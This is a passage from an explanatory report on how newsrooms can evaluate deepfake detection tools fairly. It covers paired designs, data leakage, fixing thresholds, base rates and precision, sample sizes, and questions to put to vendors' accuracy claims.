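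Using the same clips makes the comparison more precise. For a tool tested on *n* clips, let *b* be the number it gets right only with the post and *c* the number it gets right only without it. Then

$$\text{effect} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If showing the post changes the verdict from wrong to right on 60 of the 300 fakes and from right to wrong on 15, accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 10 to 20. Measuring a rise from 60% to 75% with two separate groups of fakes would require almost twice as many clips in each group for the same precision. The newsrooms should calculate the effect separately for genuine clips, because a suspicious-looking account may make people say "fake" more often whether or not the clip is fake.

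Mai and colleagues used a different paired design, which shows that the format of a test can affect the result. They recruited 529 people to listen to genuine and synthetic readings of the same sentences. People who heard one recording at a time were right 70% of the time, compared with 86% for those who heard both versions of a sentence and had to pick the fake. The researchers call the second task unrealistic because a listener will rarely have a genuine recording of the same words.

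Part of that gain comes from the task itself, because picking the fake from a pair is easier than judging one recording. These listeners caught 73% of fakes and wrongly flagged 32% of genuine recordings. The standard model of such decisions predicts that people with those rates would pick the fake from a pair about 78% of the time, so the format alone could explain about half of the gain. The newsrooms' versions avoid this problem because the question is always whether one clip is fake.

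For calls, Ho and colleagues recommend a similar comparison of four conditions: no automated defence, analysis of the sound and picture only, analysis of the conversation only, and both together.

### Clips that researchers can't collect or share

People in viral clips never agreed to appear in a test set, and copyright can also restrict use of the clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing the politicians in their fakes and using genuine footage that is in the public domain or openly licensed. But most broadcast news, interviews and debates are under copyright, so they left these out of their genuine footage. The newsrooms would lose the realism they set out to capture if they replaced their own clips with invented ones, so they will probably have to limit access to people who agree not to redistribute the material.

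Some researchers publish only links to posts, which avoids copying anything, but posts disappear. In the conference paper *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) tested audio detectors on SocialDF, a list of links mostly to Instagram videos. Some videos had been deleted and others required a login, so the researchers lost 8% or 9% of the deepfakes (the paper gives two conflicting totals) but under 1% of the genuine videos. If platforms delete the most harmful or obvious fakes first, a test built from links will change in difficulty as well as size. Archiving each clip solves this, but then somebody has to store the copies lawfully.

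Sexual deepfakes are the hardest to collect, and researchers can't collect sexual images of children at all. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) argues that such limits have steered research away from some of the worst harms. Of 389 detection papers that addressed a specific threat, 276 concerned face swaps and talking-head videos of public figures, and only one concerned sexual images that people make of classmates, colleagues and acquaintances. Raza sorted the papers by keyword without checking a sample by hand, and the first category seems to include face-swap research in general. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but the imbalance is too large for misclassification to explain.

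Raza suggests sending detectors to the organisations that already hold sexual deepfakes and having them return only the scores. Researchers could also make stand-ins with consenting adults, although Raza regards these as a minimum to try before testing on real cases. The newsrooms should leave sexual deepfakes out of their test and state clearly that its results don't apply to that category.

### Keeping the answers out of training data

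Once test clips are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. A company can check its own training data for overlap, as Miyachi and Uys did for theirs. They compared it with frames from several face-video benchmarks, using short digital fingerprints that stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. They found no overlap with the Deepfake Detection Challenge but did find near-copies of clips from the Celeb-DF collections. Including the copies had little effect, changing AUC by at most 0.017. The check can't rule out that a detector has learned a celebrity's face from other footage, and outsiders can't repeat it without the training data.

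A closed server offers stronger protection. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) describes a competition whose organisers released no data while it ran. Teams uploaded their detectors, and the organisers ran them without internet access so that no detector could send the clips out. Each team could submit up to three times a day.

Frequent submissions weaken a closed test if the organisers return a score each time. If 100 versions of a detector are all really 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the best will score nearly 74% on 1,000 clips by luck. In the SAFE audio competition, 12 teams made over 700 submissions. The newsrooms could allow one scored attempt per tool in each round.

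Closed servers also exclude some tools that journalists use. Companies such as OpenAI don't hand over their models, so a tester has to send the clips to the company. A model without internet access also can't search for the original footage. To test these tools, the newsrooms need clips that they use once and then retire.

Dated releases help with both leakage and ageing. BitMind, the company that Miyachi and Uys work for, publishes AI-generated images and videos in weekly batches. Its detectors from 15 April 2026 caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos from late June and early July, which can't have been in their training data. The batches contain no genuine media, so they can't be used to measure the false alarm rate. In another test, on videos from recent generators, the AUC was 0.864 for a November 2025 version and 0.936 for the April version, which had trained on other output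 from those generators.

The newsrooms could combine these methods by testing on new clips every six months, keeping the current round hidden, and releasing the previous round to approved researchers. They should also rerun older tools on each new round. If an unchanged tool's score falls, the new clips are harder for it.

### Thresholds and missing answers

The newsrooms should fix each tool's threshold before the test, either by using its maker's setting or by choosing one on the previous round's clips. Choosing it afterwards gives the tool information that no user has. Schäfer and Steinebach measured the difference on In-the-Wild, a collection of celebrity recordings. One detector had an F1 of 91% at a threshold chosen with the test's own labels, but only 65% at the usual 0.5. The 91% appears to cover only genuine recordings, while the 65% appears to average genuine and fake ones. Averaged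 the same way, the first figure is about 89%.

Some tools return no result when they find no face or the quality is poor. This can be sensible, but it can also hide failures. A tool that returns a result for 600 of the 1,100 labelled clips and gets 95% of those right is correct on only 52% of the whole set. Deshmukh and colleagues applied one rule for missing results to every tool. The newsrooms should do the same, and report the share of clips with a result next to the error rates.

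Evaluators should report the miss rate and false alarm rate separately, because a tool that labels everything as fake can still score well on both accuracy and F1.

### Why the share of fakes matters

GPT-5's results on the Purdue videos show how much the meaning of an alarm depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the clips examined. It caught 63% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.25% of the genuine clips. If *r* is the base rate, *c* the share of fakes caught and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

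$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,c}{r\,c+(1-r)\,f}$$

| Share of clips that are fake | Alarms that are right | "Genuine" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 81.5% (Purdue videos) | 98% | 37% |
| 50% | 91% | 72% |
| 24% (near Full Fact's share of AI-related checks) | 76% | 89% |
| 10% | 53% | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 99.96% |

The tool's error rates are the same in every row. If 100 of 10,000 clips are fake, it catches 63 of the fakes and wrongly flags about 619 genuine clips. Almost all its "genuine" verdicts are then correct, but only because almost all the clips are genuine. On the Purdue videos, nearly two-thirds of the clips it cleared were fake.

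The 9% illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict how GPT-5 would perform on a platform, because the genuine Purdue clips came from a database that includes disputed footage. Ordinary holiday videos may cause fewer false alarms. Ho and colleagues make the same point about deliberately difficult calls, and advise testers to estimate the false-alarm rate from normal traffic.

Low precision can be acceptable if false alarms do little harm. In an example by Ho and colleagues, a defence handles 100,000 calls, 100 of them fraudulent. It stops 90 of the frauds but also interrupts 999 genuine calls, so only about 8% of its interruptions are justified. That may be fine if the bank responds by calling the customer back before a large transfer, but it would be unacceptable if the bank blocked ordinary calls.

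A court has no obvious base rate, because nobody knows what share of similar disputed recordings are fake. An expert could instead report how much an alarm changes the odds:

$$\text{odds after the alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{c}{f}$$

Here *c*/*f* is 63/6.25, or about 10. If other evidence made the odds of a fake even, an alarm would raise them to about ten to one. If the odds were 1 to 99 beforehand, an alarm would raise them to only about 1 to 10, so a fake would still be unlikely. This assumes that the error rates apply to the recording in question.

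### How many genuine clips are enough

The range for GPT-5's false alarm rate is wide because it is based on only 32 genuine clips. The next table shows how the range would narrow if a larger test found the same rate. The last column assumes the share of fakes caught stays at 63%.

| Genuine clips | False alarms | 95% range for the false alarm rate | Alarms that are right if 1% of clips are fake |
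|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 1.7–20.1% | 3–27% |
| 160 | 10 | 3.4–11.1% | 5–16% |
| 320 | 20 | 4.1–9.5% | 6–14% |
| 800 | 50 | 4.8–8.1% | 7–12% |
| 3,200 | 200 | 5.5–7.1% | 8–10% |

To plan a test, the newsrooms can estimate the number of genuine clips they need for a margin of *h* either side:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,f(1-f)}{h^2}$$

If *f* is 6.25%, a margin of two percentage points requires about 560 genuine clips, and a margin of one point requires about 2,250. Halving the margin always requires four times as many clips. The 800 clips in the newsrooms' log would be enough to distinguish a tool with a 6% false alarm rate from one with 12%, but not from one with 7%.

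Small tests are as unreliable in practice as the formulas suggest. *Deepfake Detection* (2022), a survey, reports XceptionNet's accuracy on hundreds of random samples of test material. The average was about 69% at every sample size, but the standard deviation fell from nearly 15 percentage points with samples of 10 to 4.4 with samples of 100 and 1.3 with samples of 1,000.

These calculations treat every clip as independent, but clips from the same account resemble one another. If each account supplies *m* clips and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the effective number is

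$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten clips from each of 80 accounts and a correlation of 0.2 between clips from the same account, 800 clips give about as much statistical precision as 286 independent clips. Taking only one or two clips from each account gives much more precision per clip.

Platforms need test sets with far more genuine clips. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* genuine clips, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 genuine clips with no false alarms. If one video in a million were a deepfake and a detector caught 63% of them, it could raise at most one false alarm per 1.6 million genuine clips for half its alarms to be right. Showing that it meets this limit would take nearly five million genuine clips with no false alarms. No team could label that many by hand, but a platform could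 run the detector on a random sample of uploads and have people check only the clips it flags.

### Questions to ask about an accuracy claim

Lin and colleagues found that several companies advertised accuracy above 98% or 99%, while four of the nine commercial tools they tested on images were right less than 65% of the time. Ho and colleagues say that a claim such as "99% accurate" should state which generators and channels the test covered, which threshold it used and what base rate it assumed. A buyer or journalist could ask:

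- Where did the clips come from, and which ones did the testers leave out?
- What share of them were fake, and what accuracy would a program get by calling everything fake?
- How many genuine clips were there, and did they include compressed, edited or disputed footage?
- What were the miss rate and the false alarm rate, and how wide are their ranges?
- Did the testers fix the threshold before they saw the results?
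- How many clips did the tool decline to judge?
- What evidence supports the labels, and did any of it come from a detector?
- When did the fakes first appear, and could the tool have trained on them or found a fact check about them?
- Who ran the test, on which version of the tool, and how many versions did they try?
- If the tool flags a clip from the buyer's own material, how likely is that clip to be fake?
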